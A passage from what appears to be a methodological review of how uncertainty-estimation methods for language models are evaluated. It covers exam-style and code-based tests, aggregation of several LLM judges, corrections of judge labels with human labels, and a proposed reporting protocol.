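Liu and colleagues also compared MCQA-Eval with the usual procedure on QASC, where GPT-4o-mini graded the generator's own answers. With a cut-off of 0.9 on the judge's score, the two procedures ranked the six estimators based on the generator's internal states in the same order and swapped only one pair of the six sampling-based estimators. With a cut-off of 0.5, they agreed on nine of the 15 pairs of sampling-based estimators. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't tell which cut-off is most reliable, so a match at one of three cut-offs is weak evidence that MCQA-Eval gives the right order. The published order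 matches their full results only for Llama 2.

### Answers the generator didn't write

The wrong options in MCQA-Eval come from the people who wrote the exam. A generator would rarely answer "sand" to the question about climate, so an estimator gets credit for rejecting a mistake that would rarely occur in practice. The generator's real mistakes are answers to which it assigned high probability, and these should be harder to tell from correct ones.

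P(True) ranks first among the 12 estimators in 13 of MCQA-Eval's 20 combinations of generator and dataset. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who scored answers that the generators had written, found that it excelled at no task. The results may differ because a generator recognises an exam writer's wrong option, as used in MCQA-Eval, more easily than its own error. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different generators and questions.

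Liu and colleagues reply that any option has some chance of appearing as a generated answer, and that a robust estimator should handle it. That demand is reasonable, but the tiny chance of generating "sand" doesn't justify weighting it as heavily as a common mistake. They present MCQA-Eval as a complement to the usual evaluation and warn that probes trained on a generator's own answers may do worse on inserted text.

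MCQA-Eval also can't test methods that score the question instead of a particular answer. Semantic entropy, for instance, depends only on the sampled answers, so all eight options of a QASC question would get the same score. Correct and wrong options would have identical score distributions, and AUROC would be exactly 0.5 however well semantic entropy predicted the generator's mistakes. Liu and colleagues see no straightforward solution to this.

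### Code and text with formal constraints

Code and constrained text avoid both problems, because the generator writes the answer and a program checks it. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every unit test. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. They also used COLLIE, which requires text that meets formal constraints, such as a required number of words. COLLIE's designers derived the constraints from existing passages, so each problem has a solution.

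These tasks were much harder for the generators than question answering. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B got 94% of the answerable SQuAD questions right but only 49% of the COLLIE problems and 35% of the BigCodeBench tasks.

COLLIE also allowed a direct check of the judges, since the same answers had both exact labels and judges' labels. The prompt from Farquhar and colleagues suits this task badly, because two texts can satisfy the same constraint without meaning the same. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt, which presents the reference as an example and has the judge decide whether the proposed answer is correct. Only the largest judges with this second prompt produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods at all similar to the one from the exact labels. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot, while the judges' sampling temperature had little effect.

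This is a reason not to reuse a judge's prompt on a new kind of task, but it is little evidence about how judges perform on trivia questions. Comparing "Portugal" with a sentence about Portugal is easier for a language model than counting words, and the reference answer is far more useful for trivia.

The uncertainty methods also ranked differently on these tasks. EigenScore reached the top three in only 12.5% of the question-answering evaluations that averaged over judges, but both it and G-NLL did well on code, where outputs are longer. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings and concluded that no method suits every task.

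### Semantic entropy on programs

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found a more striking reversal in *Functional Entropy*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,055 Python, 386 Java and 270 SQL problems. Unit tests determined whether the Python and Java answers were correct. For SQL, a program compared the generated query's output with a reference query's output.

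Semantic entropy with the usual entailment model performed close to chance in nearly every case. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58 on Java and SQL, and between 0.50 and 0.53 on Python for four of the five generators. The entailment model couldn't distinguish programs that behave differently, so it put almost all the samples into one cluster, and the entropy was almost always near zero.

Bouchard and colleagues then replaced the entailment model with Gemini-2.5-Flash and used it to judge whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input. The resulting score, which they call functional entropy, had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python. Clustering samples by meaning therefore works on code, but the entailment model that compares meanings doesn't transfer. An evaluator who relied on the first result to choose a method for trivia questions would reject semantic entropy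 for a fault that matters much less on trivia.

*Functional Entropy* also shows how much the results vary between languages and generators. In the table, minimum token negentropy is the generator's confidence at its least certain token.

| Method | GPT-4o: Python | Java | SQL | Gemini-2.5-Flash: Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.855 | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.857 | 0.628 | 0.674 |
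| P(True) | 0.824 | 0.687 | 0.818 | 0.771 | 0.529 | 0.647 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.768 | 0.653 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| Stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.592 | 0.596 | 0.795 | 0.623 | 0.535 |

Functional entropy and two closely related methods ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of generator and language. P(True) ranked first in two of the others, including GPT-4o on SQL, but was barely better than chance for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Java. The SQL results are the least certain because, with 270 problems, a typical AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03.

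Other work on code supports adapting uncertainty methods. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts entropy and mutual-information methods to programs and reports a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and correctness. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) also labels programs with unit tests, and uses the uncertainty scores to decide which ones to regenerate.

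Unit tests are exact only for the inputs they cover, so a program with a rare bug can pass them all. Their errors are therefore usually wrong programs accepted as correct. Suppose half of the programs are correct and the tests pass 10% of the wrong ones, at random. About 9% of the programs labelled correct are then wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77. This loss is small compared with the loss from most graders of free-form text. The errors may not be random, though, since a generator could make the same subtle mistake in every sample and get a low uncertainty score.

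### Unanswerable questions and scrambled passages

Evaluators can also avoid grading the generator's replies by having the uncertainty score predict whether a question is answerable. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this with questions from the Known-Unknowns dataset that have no settled answer, and with SQuAD questions that people wrote so that the passage doesn't answer them.

In another test, they shuffled some of the words in the passage that accompanies a question. With $s$ for the share of words they moved and $x_i^{(s)}$ for the resulting prompt, the result for a method is

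$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Cor}_s\left[u\left(x_i^{(s)}\right),\ s\right]$$

where $\text{Cor}_s$ is a rank correlation over the different amounts of shuffling. A method does well if its score rises as the passage becomes more scrambled.

Both tests rely on a generator being more likely to be wrong when it lacks the information it needs. A method that didn't react at all to a missing answer or a garbled passage would be suspect, but a method that does react may still predict errors poorly.

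Suppose a test set has 100 answerable questions, of which the generator gets 60 right, and 100 unanswerable ones. A method gives every answerable question an uncertainty score of 0.1 and every unanswerable one 0.9. Its AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions is 1, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the answerable questions is 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the evaluator pools all 200 questions and counts every reply to an unanswerable one as wrong, the same method gets 0.86. Another method could predict every error on the answerable questions and still be unable to detect unanswerable ones.

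The shuffling test also can't show whether a method ranks two different questions properly, because it only compares versions of the same question. Nor does shuffling always cause errors. A generator that has learned that fado comes from Portugal can answer correctly however garbled the passage is, and a low uncertainty score is then appropriate. Ielanskyi and colleagues require only that uncertainty should not fall when the input is perturbed, but a method gets credit under their formula only if its score rises.

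Their results suggest that this test measures something different. It was the exception to their finding that length normalisation does harm, and answer length alone very strongly predicted shuffling. They leave the cause to future work.

A detector can identify unanswerable questions without assessing the model's answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) finds a direction in a model's hidden states that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with F1 scores of 75.9% to 96.4%. The direction measures a property of the question and passage, and the result doesn't show that it could detect a wrong answer to an answerable question.

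Ambiguous questions give more direct evidence that the two targets differ. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. On AmbigQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, six uncertainty scores detected ambiguous questions with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55, while classifiers trained on hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73. The scores also predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. Adding information about ambiguity raised the prediction-rejection ratio of some methods by more than 10 points. The error labels came from a small judge and AlignScore, so the size of this gain is less certain than its direction.

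### Clean labels against realistic tasks

The best argument for exact tasks is that their grading is independent of the uncertainty method. Functional entropy uses a language model to compare programs, but unit tests grade them, so the model's mistakes can't affect the grades and make the method look better than it is. Exact tasks also avoid faulty reference answers. In TriviaQA, Ielanskyi and colleagues found a question about kodkods, margays and caracals whose reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "(Wild) cat". Exact labels also take little time to produce, whereas Liu and colleagues needed about two and a half hours of judge calls to label 18,520 short answers.

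The argument against using tasks with exactly checkable answers is that a ranking of uncertainty methods on one task may not hold on another. The results on code, exams and scrambled passages all support this, and better labels can't solve it. Someone who wants to catch false statements in an assistant's answers needs to know how a method performs on such answers. Accurately graded results on Python are at best indirect evidence of that, and results on unanswerable questions concern a different ability.

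Tasks with exactly checkable answers are therefore most useful for testing a suspicion that a grader is distorting results. If a method beats answer length by a wide margin when a judge grades the answers, an evaluator can repeat the comparison on problems with numerical answers, which resemble short factual questions more than code does. If the method still leads by a wide margin, the lead is unlikely to be an artefact of grading. A lead that disappears is harder to interpret, because either the judge or the change of task could be responsible.

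Separating those explanations requires asking the same questions in both formats. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) made a similar comparison of language models' abilities and found a strong correlation between results on generation tasks and on reformulated versions that take less compute. The same may not hold for uncertainty methods, because two formats can produce the same ranking of models but differ in which score best predicts a model's mistakes. The comparison on QASC by Liu and colleagues comes closest to such a test for uncertainty methods, but a judge labelled its free-form answers. A firmer test would use human labels for those answers and rank the same methods in both formats.

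## Reducing label error, and a protocol for evaluation

Tasks with exactly checkable answers avoid most label errors, but many evaluations need far more free-form answers than people can label. In those cases, an evaluator can average the results from several judges or use a small set of human labels to correct one judge's results. Averaging reduces errors that vary from judge to judge, but finding errors that all judges make requires human labels.

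### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose SP-MoJI, short for selective prediction using a mixture of judges and instructions. Several judges with different prompts label the same answers. The evaluator computes a method's AUROC once with each of the $K$ sets of labels and averages the results:

$$\hat A_{\text{SP-MoJI}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat A_k$$

The uncertainty scores stay the same throughout. Any one set of labels contains accidental errors, which may fall on answers that a particular method ranks well. Averaging over several sets reduces the effect of this chance overlap.

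An evaluator could instead combine the labels first, for instance by majority vote, and compute a single AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that the two procedures aren't equivalent. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of the answers, independently of each other and of the uncertainty scores, and half of the answers are correct. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets about 0.74 from each judge, so the average is also 0.74. The majority label is wrong only if at least two judges err on the same answer, which happens for 2.8% of answers, so the AUROC computed from majority labels is 0.78.

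SP-MoJI therefore makes an AUROC more stable but doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. The appendix by Ielanskyi and colleagues supports voting by showing that if random errors affect fewer than half of the labels for an answer, rounding their average gives the true label. Separate AUROCs are still useful, because their spread shows how much a result depends on the judge. Once the labels exist, an evaluator can take the vote and compute the separate AUROCs with almost no extra work.

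To find out how many judges are enough, Ielanskyi and colleagues repeatedly averaged random subsets of the AUROCs from their 14 judge calls and measured how much the average varied. The standard deviation was up to 0.04 with one judge and about half that with four. Using more than ten judges reduced it little further.

These proportions follow from the design of the test, because the standard deviation of an average of values drawn at random with replacement falls with the square root of their number. It is 0.04 with one judge, 0.020 with four, 0.013 with ten and 0.011 with 14. The test does show how much single judges vary, but any other set of judges would have led to the same advice about how many to use.

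The test also can't detect an error that all 14 calls share. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 answers are correct, and methods X and Y have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75. Suppose every judge rejects the same 100 correct answers, and Y scores those answers like wrong ones. With any judge's labels, X's AUROC is then 0.74 and Y's is 0.80. The standard deviation is zero, and averaging and voting both rank Y first.

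Real judges fall between these extremes, since their errors are partly related even when the judges come from different providers. The panel used by Ielanskyi and colleagues was less varied than its size suggests. Of the 16 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature they list, 11 use a Llama-3 model, and several judges also generated answers in the study.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Four judges from four families are therefore probably a better check than ten from one, although mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed to meet the paper's target. Repeating the same judge helps only with run-to-run instability. In Yagubyan's experiment, which used deliberately close comparisons, a majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats to have a 95%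 probability of matching the verdict from 50 repeats.

Disagreement between judges can also reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious problems. One asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, but its list of accepted answers includes several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Such questions are worth checking by hand, but automatically dropping every disputed question is riskier because judges also disagree about answers that are hard to grade.

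### The ceiling set by a single judge

Asking more questions doesn't remove a judge's own bias. Anand's study examined this with 350,000 judgements, in which nine judges scored chat systems from 0 to 5. Anand split the variation in the scores into several parts. One part, $\sigma_s^2$, comes from real differences between the systems. Another, $\sigma_{sj}^2$, arises because individual judges rate particular systems unusually high or low. With $n_j$ judges and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the systems' scores is

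$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences. The formula doesn't include the number of questions because that number no longer affects the result. With a single judge, adding questions therefore can't raise reliability above a fixed limit.

The conventional target for reliability is 0.80. On questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the ceiling on reliability for one judge was 0.60 when Anand included all nine judges and 0.798 when he included only the six current models. In another comparison, which used MT-Bench's own grading instructions, one judge needed 77 questions to reach 0.75 and could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. Two judges needed 30 questions to reach 0.75.

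The same reasoning applies to uncertainty methods. Suppose their true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.04, and each judge shifts individual methods up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ceiling is then 0.80 with one judge, 0.89 with two and 0.94 with four. Both standard deviations are made up, and no study seems to have measured them for uncertainty methods.

The ceiling may well be higher for correctness labels than for chat scores, because judging a short answer against a reference is a narrower task. In Anand's results, replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 from 18 to three. When judges only had to pick the better of two replies, the ceiling was 0.986, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

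High reliability also doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Anand measures how well a few judges represent a larger population of judges, so a population that unanimously rejected long correct answers would count as perfectly reliable.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels for a random subset of the answers make it possible to estimate what the judge gets wrong. The simplest case is the generator's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let $\hat\pi$ be the share of answers the judge accepts, $\rho_+$ the share of correct answers it rejects and $\rho_-$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The corrected accuracy is

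$$\pi = \frac{\hat\pi-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 500, so the measured accuracy is 50%. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 answers and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The judge rejected 20 of the 120 and accepted none of the 80, so $\rho_+$ is one sixth and $\rho_-$ is zero. The corrected accuracy is 0.50 divided by five sixths, or 60%, which is the true value.

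*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduces a method that doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average over the answers without human labels and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the human-labeled subset. In the example, people accept 60% of the subset and the judge accepts 50%, so the 10-point difference raises the estimate from 50% to 60%.

Both corrections work here, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the human-labelled answers come from a different distribution than the answers under test, but this holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. In the data collected by Valjakka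 and colleagues, judges made more errors on Mistral's answers than on those of the other generators, so error rates may differ between the two sets. Drawing the human-labelled subset at random from the answers under test avoids this problem.

AUROC is harder to correct than accuracy. One option is to estimate the false-correct share α and the false-wrong share β on the subset and invert the shrinkage formula:

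$$A = \tfrac12+\frac{\hat A-\tfrac12}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

On the subset, the judge labels 100 answers correct, and all of them are. It labels the other 100 wrong, but 20 of those are correct. So α is 0 and β is 0.2. For method X, the formula changes the measured 0.74 to 0.80, the true value. For method Y, it changes the measured 0.80 to 0.875, which is further from the true value of 0.75. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, which is true for X but not for Y.

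Another option is to apply the idea of prediction-powered inference to the AUROC itself. The evaluator computes a method's AUROC with the judge's labels on the 800 answers without human labels. On the other 200, the evaluator computes it with both sets of labels and adds the difference:

$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \hat A^{\,\text{judge}}_{800}+\left(\hat A^{\,\text{human}}_{200}-\hat A^{\,\text{judge}}_{200}\right)$$

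On average, the difference is +0.06 for X and −0.05 for Y.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Measured with the judge's labels | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| After inverting the shrinkage formula | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| After adding the difference between human and judge labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |

This correction works for dependent errors because it estimates the judge's effect on each method directly. It has less support in the literature, though: *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) lists means, quantiles and regression coefficients as targets, and there seems to be no published version for AUROC. AUROC compares pairs of answers instead of averaging over single ones, so the correction is only approximately unbiased in small samples, and its error bars need a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data).

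The figures in the table are averages, and a single subset of 200 can give quite different results. If Y's scores follow bell curves, its corrected AUROC has a standard error of about 0.028. With only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be 0.034, so adding the judge's labels reduces it about as much as adding 100 human labels would. This reduction is useful but may not be enough to distinguish 0.75 from 0.80. The inversion is also uncertain, because with 20 errors among 100 answers, β could plausibly be between 0.12 and 0.28, which puts the corrected value for X between 0.77 and 0.83.

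If the judge's accuracy varies with a known property of the answers, an evaluator can group answers by that property and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this for judges that are more accurate on some outputs than on others. For correctness labels, the natural groups are short and long answers. This helps only if the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score within each group. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds hypothesis tests for imperfect judges, but its synthetic experiments flip labels at fixed rates, so they don't cover errors that vary with the uncertainty score.

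Removing a length bias without human labels is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length worsened the selection of the best summaries on SummEval, a set of machine-generated summaries, because human scores were higher for longer summaries (a correlation of 0.79). On another dataset, the method found a 0.58 share of the two best answers without the correction and 0.52 with it. The correction helped only where the judge preferred a style of presentation that did not raise an answer's true rank.

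### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers the judge labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when strong judges graded much weaker models.

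When judge labels far outnumber human labels, using the judge saves a share $r^2$ of the human labels, where $r$ is the correlation between human and judge labels. For Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual prompt, the error counts from Valjakka and colleagues give an $r^2$ of 0.56, so the judge could save 56% of the human labels needed to measure the generators' accuracy. The limit of one half doesn't apply because the judge labelled 88% of the answers correctly, while the generators answered 55% of the questions correctly.

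The same judge would save much less with a stronger generator. If the generator is right 95% of the time and the judge's two error rates stay the same, the saving falls to 21%. Few answers are then wrong, so most of the answers the judge labels "wrong" are actually correct. This applies to frontier models on many trivia datasets.

Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge's high agreement rate isn't enough to rank models reliably. A judge that labels 90% of answers correctly can still overstate one model's accuracy by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further information, we can trust its labels to rank two models only if their accuracies differ by more than 20 points.

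*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies how metrics can reduce the number of human labels needed to compare two machine translation systems. The saving depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between the two systems' human scores on the same input, so a metric can be good at grading single translations but of little help in comparing systems. Gao and colleagues propose choosing metrics by how many labels they would save, and the same principle makes sense for graders of uncertainty methods. A judge whose labels predict the gap between two methods well is more useful than one that predicts it poorly but agrees with people slightly more often.

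### A protocol for comparing uncertainty methods

The studies explicitly recommend some of the steps in the table, while others follow from how label errors affect AUROC or from mistakes in published evaluations.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State what counts as a correct answer | Recommended by Valjakka and colleagues |
| 2. Fix the answers, settings and graders before comparing methods | Follows from the finding that a flattering grader can lift most methods |
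| 3. Validate the grader on human labels inside the uncertainty evaluation | Recommended by Ilia and Aziz |
| 4. Test whether the grader's errors are related to each score | Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing errors with confidence; the numerical test follows from the AUROC analysis |
| 5. Include length baselines | Follows from the regrading results |
| 6. Keep the judge separate from the generator, the uncertainty method and the training of probes | Santilli and colleagues warn about a shared model; the rest follows from how probes learn |
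| 7. Report several graders, the generator's accuracy and paired confidence intervals | Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend several judges; the rest follows from the shrinkage formula and sampling theory |
| 8. Release the answers, scores and labels | Follows from the value of regrading |

### Decisions before the comparison

The criterion comes first because it can change more labels than the choice of judge. It should cover true and false additions, refusals, answers that name several candidates, and questions with more than one right answer. Writing it down lets the judge and the human annotators apply the same rule. Valjakka and colleagues add that the criterion has to match the benchmark's purpose. For example, reference faithfulness is often the right criterion when a model summarises a document, but it is a poor test of whether a trivia answer is true.

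The evaluator should then generate one set of answers and use it for every method. If each method has its own prompt or answers, a difference in AUROC may reflect the generator's accuracy or the length of its answers. Methods that need further samples should all share one set of them.

Evaluators also need to fix in advance any settings that affect the result, including each grader's cut-off, the judge's prompt and the direction of each uncertainty score. Otherwise they could choose whichever grader makes their own method look best. Flipping a score because it performed worse than chance makes a failure look like a success. If a cut-off needs tuning, evaluators should tune it on separate questions.

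The judge should be a different model from the generator and from any model that the uncertainty method uses to compare or rate answers. A probe needs one grader for its training labels and another for its test labels. Even unrelated models share errors, so using separate models reduces the risk that the judge and the method make the same mistakes but does not remove it. The human labels should therefore include answers from every method's test set.

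Every comparison should include answer length, the mean length of the samples and a simple score such as sequence probability as baselines, because a method that needs more computation is worth using only if it beats them. A high AUROC for length is also a reason to examine the grader.

### Checking the grader inside the evaluation

Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing the evaluation based on human labels with the one based on the grader's labels. They argue that measuring the grader's accuracy isn't sufficient, because its errors are usually related to the uncertainty scores. The result of the comparison applies only to the task, generators, uncertainty methods and metric used in it, so citing another paper's validation is no substitute.

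The evaluator draws questions at random and has people label the answers from every generator without showing them the grader's labels or the uncertainty scores. A second person labels part of the set, which shows how much agreement is possible. The evaluator then computes each method's AUROC with the human labels and again with the grader's, and compares the gaps between methods. Raising every method's AUROC equally leaves their order unchanged, but the order may change if the grader raises one method's AUROC by 0.05 and lowers another's by 0.06, as in the example with X and Y.

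Ilia and Aziz found that 100 human labels per combination of generator and dataset were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They estimated each grader's accuracy with a Bayesian model that also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Distinguishing between uncertainty methods that perform similarly takes more labels, because with 100 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05.

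The test for related errors uses the same labels. Among the answers that people labelled correct, the evaluator computes

$$P(u_{\text{accepted}} < u_{\text{rejected}})$$

where "accepted" and "rejected" refer to the grader's label. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the score, the result is 0.5. A higher value means that the grader rejects the correct answers to which the method gave high uncertainty, which flatters the method. In the example, X has a value of 0.50 and Y has 0.80. The evaluator repeats the calculation on the answers that people labelled wrong, where a value above 0.5 also favours the method.

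This test has little power if the grader makes few errors. With 200 human labels in the example, it compares 20 rejected answers with 100 accepted ones, and the standard error is about 0.07. A value of 0.80 is clearly different from 0.5, but 0.60 could easily be chance. A result near 0.5 on a small sample therefore doesn't prove that the errors are harmless.

An evaluator can find more errors by having people label additional answers on which two graders disagree, since at least one grader must be wrong about each. The evaluator must then weight every labeled answer by the inverse of its chance of being selected. Otherwise the evaluator will overestimate how often graders err, as in the human comparison in *The Illusion of Progress*.

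If the test finds related errors, the evaluator can revise the judge's prompt and validate the judge again on new answers, or use the human labels to correct the AUROCs. The evaluator can also repeat the comparison on answers that can be checked exactly, to test whether a method's lead depends on the grader.

### What to report

Results should include each method's AUROC under each grader, not only the average across graders. If a method leads under every judge and on the human-labelled subset, its lead is fairly secure. If the order changes from judge to judge, the evidence doesn't support a ranking, however small the sampling error. One overlap grader is worth reporting for comparison with older papers, but it shouldn't count as another judge when ranking the methods.

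Papers should report the generator's accuracy alongside AUROCs, because random label errors shrink AUROCs more when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The human-labelled subset also provides α and β, which let readers estimate the size of this effect. Papers that claim a method is well calibrated should also report the corrected accuracy, because an overly strict judge makes a well-calibrated method look overconfident.

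Confidence intervals should describe the gap between two methods instead of each method separately. Suppose two methods have AUROCs near 0.75 on 400 answers, half of them correct. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024. Both methods score the same answers, so their sampling errors tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between those errors is 0.8, the gap has a standard error of about 0.015, and a lead of 0.04 is fairly clear. If the errors were unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of 0.034, and the same lead could easily be chance.

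A bootstrap can account for this correlation. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes both AUROCs on the questions drawn, and records the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Questions are the right unit to draw because answers or claims from the same question aren't independent. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the judge's errors, so it can be narrow even when the gap is biased.

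Repeated judge calls need to be checked for stored and empty replies. The service Anand used returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some reasoning judges also returned empty replies because the limit on output length was too low. A program that treats an empty reply as "no" would silently turn these failures into wrong labels.

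Released data should include the questions, references, graded answers, additional samples, uncertainty scores, raw judge replies and human labels. Other researchers can then apply a new grader without rerunning the generators. Valjakka and colleagues published their 900 labels, and Ilia and Aziz published their answers and annotations. Papers should also report the exact version of each judge, because providers change or withdraw models. In an audit by Anand, 91% of papers with judged comparisons named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version.

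### Elo ratings for combining results

A comparison over many datasets and generators produces a large table, and authors may emphasise the rows that suit their method. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose summarising such tables with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Each game compares two uncertainty methods on one combination of dataset and generator, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. All methods start at 1,000 points, and the ratings change slightly after each of 100,000 games. A method with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of beating its rival on a randomly chosen combination.

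Elo ratings can include methods that were tested on different, partly overlapping sets of tasks. They also avoid a problem that averages have when random label errors shrink the gaps between methods more on some datasets than on others, because a win counts the same whatever the size of the gap. However, on a dataset where the errors have almost eliminated the gap, the winner is close to random, which pulls the ratings together.

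However, an Elo rating ignores the size of each win. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.002 AUROC on six datasets and loses by 0.10 on four. A's Elo rating is then about 70 points higher, although B's average AUROC is 0.039 higher and most users would choose B.

The overall rating also depends on which experiments Ielanskyi and colleagues ran. Their list of graded runs includes nine on COLLIE, the constrained-writing task, and two on TriviaQA. If the games draw runs at random, COLLIE has more than four times the influence of TriviaQA, a weighting that isn't based on how people use the methods. Their separate ratings for question answering, code and other tasks are more informative than the combined one.

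The 100,000 Elo games reuse a few dozen results, so they add no evidence beyond those results. Ielanskyi and colleagues report the variance of the ratings over the last 1,000 games, which shows whether the ratings have stabilized but not whether new datasets would change the ranking of methods. An evaluator could estimate how much the ranking depends on the choice of datasets by resampling whole datasets and recomputing the ratings. Elo also can't correct biased labels. If all the labels came from ROUGE-L, a length baseline could win most of its games and earn a high rating.

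Elo ratings are therefore a reasonable supplement to a table of AUROC gaps with confidence intervals, but a poor replacement for it.

### Costs

Labels from several judges are cheap compared with the rest of the evaluation. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that their judge calls used fewer than 40 million tokens in total and cost about $40, whereas generating the answers and computing the uncertainty scores took around 600 GPU-hours. The judges usually replied with only two or three tokens, so nearly all the cost came from reading the prompts. Judges that reason before answering cost considerably more, so the researchers excluded them. Since four judges provide most of the gain in stability, a small evaluation could cost much less than $40.

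Human labeling is the main additional work. At an assumed two minutes per answer, 200 labels take just under seven hours, and having a second person label a third of them adds about two more. At the same speed, validating 100 answers for each combination of four generators and three question sets, as Ilia and Aziz did, would take 40 hours. Checking long answers against outside sources would take longer.

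It is easy to underestimate how many labels a precise correction needs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval on accuracy narrower than 0.1. The judge in this example accepts 30% of wrong answers, 90% of correct ones and 30% of the test answers, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted half of the test answers, an interval of that width would need almost 900 labels by their formula. Evaluators with a small labeling budget may do better to use it to detect a biased grader than to correct every AUROC to the second decimal place.
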